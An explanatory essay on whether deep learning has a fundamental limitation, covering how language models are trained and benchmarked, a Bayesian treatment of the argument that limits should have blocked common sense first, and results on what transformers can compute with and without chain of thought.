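# Common sense and abstract reasoning in deep learning, and whether its limits should have appeared earlier

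## Deep learning and how its models are trained

Someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash wants their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there too. In a different kind of test, a person studies three pairs of coloured grids and works out how the left-hand grid in each pair changes into the right-hand one, for example that every closed shape turns solid yellow. The person then makes the same change to a new grid.

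The car-wash question requires common sense, which is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share, and the ability to apply it unprompted. The grid puzzle requires abstract reasoning, which means finding a rule that does not depend on surface details and applying it to new cases. Researchers disagree about how much of either ability deep learning, the method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce. The car-wash question became well known in early 2026, when a user of the social network Mastodon put it to four AI assistants. All four answered "walk", according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

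### Networks, weights and error

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight* (a stored number that sets how strongly one unit affects another), adds up the results, and passes on the total after a fixed adjustment, such as turning negative totals into zero. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Programmers don't specify the patterns that an image network detects. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, the first layers of such a network might detect edges and simple shapes, and later layers might combine these into patterns such as faces.

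The weights come from training. They typically start out random, and the outputs are useless. A training program feeds in a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. The program then repeats this with more batches. *Deep Learning for AI*, a 2021 review by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, calls it very surprising that such a simple recipe does so well once the data and the computation get large. The three, who had shared the Turing Award for this line of work, think depth is a key ingredient, since shallow networks do not work as well.

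They also have an explanation of why a network can cope with cases that nobody trained it on. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. If *Tuesday* and *Thursday* have very similar lists, they have very similar effects on the network's later computations, so what the network has learned about one day carries over to the other. Older AI systems used symbols and rules of inference that programmers wrote by hand, and those symbols had no internal structure that could make one similar to another.

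Nearly all current language models use a network design from 2017 called the *transformer*. Its main component, attention, lets each word in a text draw on other words. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of other words, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses those proportions to compute a weighted average of the values. In the car-wash question, this lets the word "there" take in information from "car wash" several words earlier. Whether the network also brings in the fact that washing a car requires the car depends on the weights it learned in training.

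### From predicting text to working through problems

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. Given the opening of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Because the correct token is already in the text, developers need no human labels and can use an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those figures cover the model's training as a whole,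 and some of the material is synthetic, meaning that earlier models generated it.

Developers call the prediction stage *pre-training* and its product a *base model*. A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It will continue a false statement as readily as a true one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes base models as reproducing the patterns of their training data indiscriminately. Still, GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI announced in 2020, could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after a few examples in its prompt, without any training aimed at those tasks.

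Two further steps turn a base model into an assistant. The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. The second is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting these choices. The training program then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the comparisons.

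Most of the recent gains in reasoning come partly from another kind of reinforcement learning, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program checks each attempt by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable, without showing the model how to solve the problem.

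In one widely used version, called GRPO, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time, or partial credit for getting closer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook organised around failed training runs, devotes several chapters to this difficulty. Verma also argues that such training strengthens a model's existing abilities without adding new ones. This would matter a good deal if it held in general, but the book's runs used one or a few graphics processors, and the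 leading laboratories train on a vastly larger scale.

The order of the stages is clearest for models whose developers publish the training process. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pre-training, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, followed by fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The checkable problems can also come from outside mathematics. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a mixture that includes riddles, table manipulation, multiple-choice questions from law exams and tasks with images.

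A *reasoning model* is a language model that has had enough of this training to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The intermediate text is its *chain of thought*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once, then gave weak explanations of how each line fit. A reasoning system went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. The written steps help because every token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so a longer text gives the network more rounds of computation and a place to store intermediate results.

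Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of grid puzzles and games called ARC-AGI, dates it to 2022 in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and traces its development to o1, the first model OpenAI sold with the technique built in. Since then, developers have been able to scale the computation used for each answer as well as for training, and their customers can also increase the amount used for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for programmers lists five settings for reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". On the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, every record-holder from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro a year later was a reasoning model.

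### What a test score measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. How its makers chose the problems affects what a score means. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,145 questions similar to the car-wash question, keeping the candidates that a strong reasoning model got wrong. They acknowledge that the benchmark exposes a weakness and that a low score on it does not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

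Scores also depend, sometimes heavily, on the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a test. On one variant of an ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while looking at other games in the public set. On a different game it scored 0.0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably concludes that the model had no trouble reading the screen or sending moves, and that the harness supplied a strategy that helped in only one of the two games. The foundation therefore leaves special harnesses out of its official ranking. Laboratories make their own choices. A footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 discloses that the company ran ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that changes two settings, neither aimed specifically at that test.

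*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It easily happens by accident when the data includes trillions of tokens from the web, and a contaminated score may reflect recall. Keeping the test items private helps, but a model can still train on similar ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model's chain of thought correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt gave no colour code and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material, though not necessarily on the private puzzles. The foundation suspects that a developer can, deliberately or not, have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, until the private ones contain little that is new to it.

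This is why people in the field ask how far a test case lies from the training data. They call a case *in-distribution* if the training examples would lead one to expect cases like it, and *out-of-distribution* if it differs from them in some way that matters. The distinction is not always clear. A sum of two eight-digit numbers may never have appeared anywhere before, yet it follows a rule that the training text illustrates many times. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, uses arithmetic to explain how a network might get from recall to rules. Memorising some sums is easier than encoding addition, so a small network with little data will memorise. But the internet contains too many sums to store, and past some point encoding addition becomes the easiest way to predict them all. Two networks can therefore score the same on familiar sums even though only the one that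 has encoded addition can handle new ones.

### Two expectations

In December 2026 the strongest models on general release are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted in November that the OpenAI model scores slightly lower on various benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement describes loosely specified engineering work that runs for days, with the model directing hundreds of other AI agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Even the older GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics.

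One camp expects deep learning to reach human-level general intelligence through ordinary improvements and scaling, which means using more computation, data and weights while leaving the method largely unchanged. Gwern argued for this view in 2020, when GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and the gains from size showed no sign of levelling off. On this view, intelligence comes from applying simple units and simple learning rules to varied experience at a large enough scale. The other camp thinks an essential idea is missing. François Chollet, who began the ARC-AGI series, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's absorption in language models. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the more technical argument that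 reasoning models succeed where the base model already knows enough about a subject and exact checking is possible, whereas human reasoning does not depend on subject knowledge in this way. Models have since almost completely solved the games that accompanied this argument. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Bengio and colleagues do not fit neatly into either camp. In 2021 they listed out-of-distribution cases and deliberate step-by-step reasoning among deep learning's open challenges, and they treated both as problems for deep learning researchers to work on.

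## The argument that limits should have shown up before common sense

Some people who expect deep learning to reach human-level general intelligence argue from what it has already achieved. Their argument concerns a *fundamental limitation*, meaning a barrier short of human-level ability that more scale and ordinary improvements to deep learning would not remove. It has three premises:

1. If deep learning had a fundamental limitation, that limitation would probably have blocked common sense or something easier.
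2. Deep learning has acquired common sense and some abstract reasoning.
3. Further progress will come from the same kind of method.

Therefore, a fundamental limitation is less likely than it was before deep learning got this far.

This version is a reconstruction. Its parts appear mainly in two interviews with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, and in Gwern's scaling essay, but neither sets out all three premises together. Gwern comes closest to premise 1. Critics often say that only true generalisation and reasoning can handle the long tail of unusual cases in driving or language. Gwern replies that if they are right, a model that handles those cases must have learned to generalise and reason.

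In support of premise 2, an essay in the magazine Noema says that GPT-3 and Google's dialogue model LaMDA can do some common-sense reasoning, contrary to the assumption that neural networks cannot manipulate symbols. Ngo defends something like premise 3 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He says neural networks have improved for about 70 years while people gave them more computation and made relatively few big changes to the algorithms. He therefore finds it plausible that human-level AI needs no big paradigm shift, though he is very uncertain how much progress in algorithms it will take. Without premise 3, the record of today's methods would be weak evidence about whatever replaced them.

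The conclusion is only that a limit has become less likely. How much less depends mostly on premise 1.

### Why common sense seemed a good test

Many AI researchers used to think that common sense requires nearly every other part of intelligence. The car-wash question helps explain why, since it leaves unsaid nearly everything a person needs to know to answer it. A system with no grasp of objects, cause and effect, or what people want would get such questions wrong, at least once they varied too much for it to memorise the answers.

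The sceptics' own writings point the same way. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, to which Robert Long and Asya Bergal contributed in about 2019, collects published arguments for doubt. It names six capacities that some researchers considered necessary for human-level intelligence and difficult or impossible to engineer with the methods of the time:

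- building causal models of the world
- combining known meanings into new ones
- learning abstract rules
- handling hierarchical structure, such as that of a sentence
- transferring lessons from one task to another
- using common sense to understand language and new situations

The first five are plausibly parts of the sixth, common sense. If deep learning could not produce one of them, it should have failed at common sense.

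Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, distinguishes three levels of inference. Association concerns what tends to go together, intervention what will happen if someone takes a certain action, and counterfactual inference what would have happened if things had been different. According to Ngo's *Deep learning* (2018), a blog post on sceptical arguments, Pearl places deep learning at the level of association. Whether to walk or drive is a question about an intervention, so a system limited to association would have no general way to answer it.

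Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also expected deep learning's limits to appear early, in abilities most children have by the time they start school. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he stood by his earlier claim that deep learning techniques lack ways of representing causal relationships and have no obvious means of logical inference. He expected them to have difficulty with ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to", and thought they were a long way from using knowledge of what objects are for.

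These predictions are the best support for premise 1 because the people who made them believed in a limit and had no wish to make deep learning look good. Ngo also took the criticisms seriously. In 2018 he was fairly confident that some variety of neural network would produce the next breakthroughs, but he thought several of the objections were a long way from being overcome. By late 2022 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had not seen a compelling case that deep learning is on the wrong track.

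But Premise 1 assumes that success in one area of intelligence is evidence of ability in others. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, rejects this in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He argues that only someone who thinks of intelligence as an all-powerful elixir would care whether the best automatic driver would also make a good babysitter. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, deep learning could acquire common sense and still lack many of the others. Pinker also complains that people judge how near general intelligence is by how "gobsmacked" they are at what the models can do, without analyzing what general intelligence would consist of.

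That is a fair complaint, and Ngo's answers meet it only partly. He told 80,000 Hours that humans are clearly doing *something* that lets them do science and mathematics and build rockets, whatever one calls it. On AXRP he suggested that pattern recognition and explicit reasoning are closely related, citing *The Enigma of Reason*, which treats reasoning as pattern matching in which the patterns have the right kind of justification. If so, a method that recognises the patterns in everyday situations already has much of what deliberate reasoning requires. His examples are scientists who think in metaphors and mathematicians who visualise numbers as objects. These make the idea attractive, but they don't establish that a network strong in pattern recognition must become strong in explicit reasoning.

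### Moravec's paradox and the order of abilities

Premise 1 also assumes that tasks can be ordered by difficulty, and that common sense is far enough along that most limits would have taken effect by the time a system reached it. People find common sense easy and research mathematics hard, but for machines it has often been the other way round. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts it as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Computers beat the world chess champion decades before any robot could reliably clear a table. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, which therefore feel effortless, while algebra is a recent and awkward use of the same brain. So how difficult a task feels to people is a poor guide to how difficult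 it is for a network that learns from text.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ngo responded to people who say AI can't be dangerous because it can't load a dishwasher or fold laundry. He said that some kinds of reasoning, advanced language and coding can come well before physical skills, and he called the ordering of tasks "a pretty open question". The host, Rob Wiblin, then brought up Moravec's paradox. Ngo's reply is a good one, but it also casts doubt on premise 1. If we can infer little about a machine's reasoning from its failure to fold laundry, we may also be able to infer little about whether it can do what remains from its success with common sense, because the order of abilities is equally uncertain in both cases.

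*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a related observation in a note. Other researchers had suggested that better measures of progress might make the new abilities of larger models predictable, but Ngo and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had successfully predicted such an ability before it appeared. If researchers can't forecast which ability will come next, they can hardly be confident about which one a limit would block first.

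An optimist can answer that Moravec's paradox puts common sense on the *difficult* side, since people use it without effort or instruction and machines went without it for decades. On that reading, it should have come late and getting it counts for more, so the paradox would support premise 1. This is a decent answer if the paradox is a fixed rule, but it works less well if the order in which machines gain abilities depends on the method. Older programs, with their hand-written rules, had arithmetic and logic from the start but lacked common sense, because nobody could write all of it down. Language models learned to hold a conversation before they could reliably add long numbers. For most of the decades in which common sense seemed so difficult, researchers were working with a different kind of system.

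Ngo mentioned another possible order, based on how long a task takes a person. In 2022 he found it hard to think of a one-second or three-second task that language models couldn't do, but easier to think of one-minute or five-minute ones. He compared the models to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for quick, instinctive judgement, and thought they were further from being able to reflect or notice that a line of thought had gone wrong. He expected the task lengths models could handle to increase, and they have. Claude Fable 5.2 works for days on engineering tasks.

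If this order by time is right, much of common sense comes near the beginning, since people answer such questions almost at once. Passing them would rule out only the limits that take effect very early. An optimist could reasonably point to the long engineering tasks, but then those tasks support the conclusion and common sense adds little. Models' successes and failures also don't follow the order very closely. The four assistants that answered "walk" in early 2026 got a two-second question wrong, when models could already do far longer programming tasks.

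### Common sense in text

Common sense may also have been unusually easy for language models to learn. Gwern remarks that human writing implicitly relies on logic, causality and object permanence (the fact that things continue to exist when nobody is looking at them). A story in which someone drops a glass and then fetches a broom depends on a good deal of everyday physics, and the internet contains an enormous number of such stories. A network trained on them learns a lot of common sense. It learns much less about things people seldom write down, such as how to move one's fingers while tying a knot, or the failed attempts that came before a discovery. A limit could therefore appear in one of those areas rather than in common sense.

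Gwern's own description of training supports a different conclusion, because in it common sense comes near the end. The description measures error in bits per character. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so an error of 3 bits means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely characters. Gwern's rough figures are:

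| What the model has learned | Error in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance, for comparison | about 0.7 |

The errors that remain late in training include predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt" and forgetting whether a character is alive. Such mistakes barely affect the score. Even a model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would lose less than 0.02 bits per character, and Gwern puts the later errors at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Training therefore corrects spelling early, while errors like the one about ice cream get only a very weak correction and are fixed after the easier gains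 are used up. If so, a model with good common sense has already learned most of what it can from prediction, which leaves little room for a limit to appear later. This is the optimists' best reply to the objection that text makes common sense easy.

But matching people at prediction, by at least one reasonable measure, is not enough to match their abilities. According to *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were all better than humans at predicting the next word, yet they did not answer questions as well as people do. Gwern, by contrast, estimated in 2020 that even a much larger successor to GPT-3 would fall short of people at prediction. The first claim is based on accuracy, or how often the model's first choice is right, whereas Gwern's estimate is in bits per character, which also depend on how much probability the model gives to the alternatives.

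*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* also suggests a way for the optimists to revise their argument. They could claim that a model approaching the *best possible* prediction, far better than people's, would have to develop internal circuits for most or all intelligent behaviour. This version is more plausible, but it is difficult to test because nobody knows how close any particular model is to the best possible prediction.

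Gwern also had doubts about the idea. Learning the subtle things might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, in which case existing models would never get past poor performance. Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that the approach apparently worked. GPT-3 was good evidence against the most pessimistic of these possibilities, but it could not show that the last and hardest part of the gap would close too.

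### Limits that common sense would not reveal

Some abilities may have little to do with common sense. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems whose solutions, in its view, human-level AI still needs:

- hierarchical planning, which means dividing a large goal into smaller ones and those into smaller ones again
- continual learning, which for a language model would mean learning from experience after its training has ended
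- learning from video
- data efficiency, or learning from few examples
- generalisation
- reliability

Generalisation is arguably part of common sense, since people constantly apply what they know to new situations. The case for the other problems is weaker. Someone with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting memories, can still tell you to drive to the car wash. A system could likewise have plenty of everyday knowledge but no way to add to it. The post goes too far when it denies that language models have made progress on *any* of the six problems, because they can complete days of engineering work, which requires planning and a fair degree of reliability. But progress on a problem doesn't show that the method can solve it completely.

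*A Bear Case* argues that language models have nearly all the necessary pieces but lack the judgement to recognise good ideas. In a brainstorming session, the person picks the promising directions, and the result depends on these few choices. Left alone, the models supposedly pick the obviously correct ideas no more often than chance would. That now looks much too pessimistic for a model that can direct hundreds of agents through loosely specified work. But *A Bear Case* also says the fault had seemed easy to fix ever since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2. Premise 1 leaves little room for an ability that looks like a small addition to what already works yet stays missing through several generations of models.

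People may also be bad at noticing what a model lacks. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AI to computer graphics, where a character could look real until the next year's software simulated how hair moves, and the older character's hair then looked like a cartoon. In the same way, each new model impresses people until a better one shows what was missing. At the GPT-5 press briefing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that human-level AI would arrive when systems could learn continuously. The author had never heard him mention that gap.

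Optimists see this as changing the test, because skeptics who move the barrier whenever deep learning reaches it are no longer making a prediction. Gwern asks people who are certain that general AI is decades away what specific task or number would change their minds. Ngo makes a milder demand in his AXRP interview. He thinks that once networks use as much computation as a human brain, or even as much as all the brains in human history, anyone who expects them to be much worse than brains needs a specific reason. Without such a reason, he thinks people should give significant credence to networks reaching human generality, though he does not say it would be nearly certain.

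Both demands seem reasonable, and some sceptics can meet them. Continual learning is a specific ability, and anyone who named it as the barrier before models had common sense has no reason to give up that view now. Sceptics who first named common sense and later switched to continual learning may be right about the new barrier, but they have made a new prediction, and the general view behind their old one has lost some support.

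### The argument in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far the argument should move someone. Let L be the claim that deep learning has a fundamental limitation, and let C be the observation that it has reached common sense. Then

P(L given C) = P(C given L) × P(L) ÷ [P(C given L) × P(L) + P(C given no L) × P(no L)].

The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The example starts with a 50% chance of a limit. It assumes that without one, deep learning had a 90% chance of reaching common sense by now and a 10% chance of needing longer.

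If premise 1 is right, most limits would have prevented common sense. If a limit would still allow common sense 30% of the time, the chance that there is a limit falls from 50% to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. If most limits instead affect other abilities, and a limit would allow common sense 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.45), or 47%.

Both calculations use the same observation, but they differ in how surprising common sense would be if a limit existed. With the first set of numbers, common sense is three times as likely without a limit as with one, and with the second set it is only slightly more likely. Two people can therefore agree that models have common sense and still disagree about what follows, and better common-sense tests won't settle the disagreement. Gwern also asks sceptics how the world would look different if today's systems were *not* on a path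 to success. This is in effect a request for the disputed number, the probability that models would show common sense even if a limit existed.

P(C given L) depends on where a limit would be. Let q be the chance that a limit, if there is one, lies at common sense or before it. A limit there would rule out common sense, and a limit anywhere else would leave the 90% unchanged. So P(C given L) = 0.9 × (1 − q), and the two cases above correspond to q = 2/3 and q = 1/9. The 0.9 cancels out in Bayes' rule, so if the chance of a limit starts at p, it becomes p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq) once common sense has appeared.

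| Starting chance of a limit | If q = 1/9 | If q = 1/2 | If q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 25% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 57% |

According to Premise 1, a limit would *probably* have blocked common sense or something easier, so q is more than one half. Anyone who accepts that and started with a 50% probability that there is a limit should end below 33%. Someone who started at 80% can accept the premise, even with q at 2/3, and still think a limit is more likely than not.

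Everyone now estimates q already knowing that models acquired common sense. This tempts sceptics to say they never expected a limit there, and optimists to say everybody did. What people wrote beforehand partly protects against this hindsight bias. Marcus, Pearl and the capacities that AI Impacts collected all suggest a fairly high q. The uncertain order of abilities and the amount of common sense in text suggest a lower one. A value around one half seems easier to defend than 1/9 or 9/10, though others could weigh the same material differently.

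Premise 2 also includes abstract reasoning, which is a second piece of evidence as strong as the first only if a limit that spared common sense would often have blocked abstract reasoning. In that case, an observation three times as likely without a limit would lower the chance of a limit from 25% to 10%. But if both abilities come from the same training on much the same data, one limit might well spare both, and the second observation would add little.

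Doubt about premise 2 has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that there is a limit, and is only 70% sure that models really have common sense rather than a good imitation of it. If models don't have it, that is strong evidence *for* a limit, because without one they probably would by now. If a limit would allow common sense 30% of the time, the probability of a limit is 25% if models have common sense and 87.5% if they don't. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 87.5%, or about 44%, so most of the drop from 50% to 25% disappears. If a limit would allow common sense 80% of the time, the same calculation gives about 53%, slightly above the starting point.

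## What a fundamental limitation would be

How likely a limit was to block common sense depends on what is limited. People who think deep learning has a fundamental limitation may mean any of four things:

- a limit on computation: no setting of the network's weights would produce the right answers
- a limit on training: suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them
- a limit on data: training could find suitable weights, but only with more text or experience than anyone can supply
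- a limit on continued learning: the system stops learning when its training ends

Each predicts a different kind of failure, and scale can hide some of them for years.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 3 and 5. The ball moves to 2 and then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends up at 3. In the general version of this task, a language model reads a list of n swaps, where n can be arbitrarily large, and has to name the ball's final position immediately after reading the list.

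The model has a fixed number of layers, so a list of a million swaps gets no more rounds of computation than a list of four. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) works out what such a network can do by comparing it with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and checks whether at least k of them (or, for some gates, at most k) are "yes". TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, is the same for every input length n, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

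Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if each number inside it is limited to roughly log n bits, where n is the length of the input. That is enough precision to tell the input positions apart (20 bits can label about a million). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that the usual proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Attention mostly computes averages over the whole input, which threshold gates can do at a fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

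Counting is well within TC⁰. If someone flips a light switch n times, the light's final state depends only on whether n is odd, and a network can add up the flips in any order. The order of cup swaps matters, and one way to handle it is to combine the swaps in pairs. In the example, the first two swaps together carry a ball from 1 to 5, and the last two carry it from 5 to 3, so all four carry it from 1 to 3. Each round halves the list. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so the number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

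A cleverer method can manage with a fixed depth if there are four cups or fewer. For five cups, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that can grow in proportion to log n. A fixed-depth method for five cups would therefore mean that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but this is unproved, and the claim that a transformer can't track the cups in one pass depends on it.

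In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open the even more basic question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n). AI has settled a lot of complexity theory since then, but none of the 40 headings on theoretical computer science in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's October results, is a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

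Proofs of this kind are difficult because they have to rule out every possible method. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof of the conjecture P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of neural network weights fails on certain problems. He doesn't expect to see such a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson now thinks that one is not far off (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹, but if Aaronson is right about the pace of progress, the assumption about the cups may also be proved soon.

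The theorem applies as n grows without bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that transformers may solve small cases easily. In the cups example, a "small" case could still involve many swaps. A network with 100 layers that spent five of them on each round of pairing would have enough layers for a million swaps. If a model of that size loses track of the ball after thirty swaps, the cause is more likely its training than its depth.

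### Writing the steps down

The task is much easier for a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap, because each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a number of written steps proportional to n is enough for the cups problem and for any other problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states. With more steps, a transformer can solve more problems. The table combines their results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected, some of which assume an idealised form of attention.

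| Intermediate tokens for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The five cups and every similar tracking problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

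In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads a square, writes on it and moves one square left or right. The network has nowhere to store the tape, so it records each move and each symbol in the tokens it writes. To read the current square, the network adds up the past moves to locate the head, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up the symbol written then. Each step of the machine takes one token.

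So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the limit on a single pass is real, but a transformer that can write before it answers doesn't have it. (Whether reasoning models are an ordinary improvement or a new idea is a separate question.) In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal tentatively proposed a "parallelism tradeoff", in which any network as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Parallel processing makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens, so they saw a possible weakness in scaling itself. Chain of thought gives up some of that parallelism, because the model has to produce its tokens one at a time. Even a polynomial number of steps can take far too much compute with a large model.

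### Weights that training does not find

These proofs construct suitable weights, which shows that such weights exist. A training program has to reach them through small corrections on examples, and it may end up with different weights.

François Chollet combined the two problems in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the blog of Keras, the deep learning software he had created. He described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like a series of hand movements that uncrumple a ball of paper. He argued that most programs cannot be expressed in this form at any practical size, and that training may be unable to learn those that can. He concluded that anything that requires reasoning, such as programming or long-term planning, was out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ...". For example, he said that no deep learning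 model could learn to read a product description and write the code, even with a training set of up to millions of descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written for it.

That prediction was wrong. His argument about what networks can *express* was partly right for the networks of 2017, which answered in one pass, and the TC⁰ results are in effect an exact version of it. But a model that writes out tokens and reads them back no longer performs a single smooth transformation, and polynomial-time problems include most of what people want programs for. "Most programs" is also an odd standard, because most possible programs are long strings of arbitrary instructions that people couldn't learn either.

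Chollet's point about *learning* has held up better. He distinguished "local generalization", which is limited to cases close to the training data, from the "extreme generalization" of people, who can adapt to new situations with little or no new data. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few.

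*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, by the AI researcher Joar Skalse, illustrates the problem using a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The network is trained to copy binary numbers, but all the training numbers are odd, so their last digit is always 1. A network that always outputs 1 in the last place makes no mistakes in training but gets every even number wrong. Some weights would let the network copy any number, but nothing in the training favours them.

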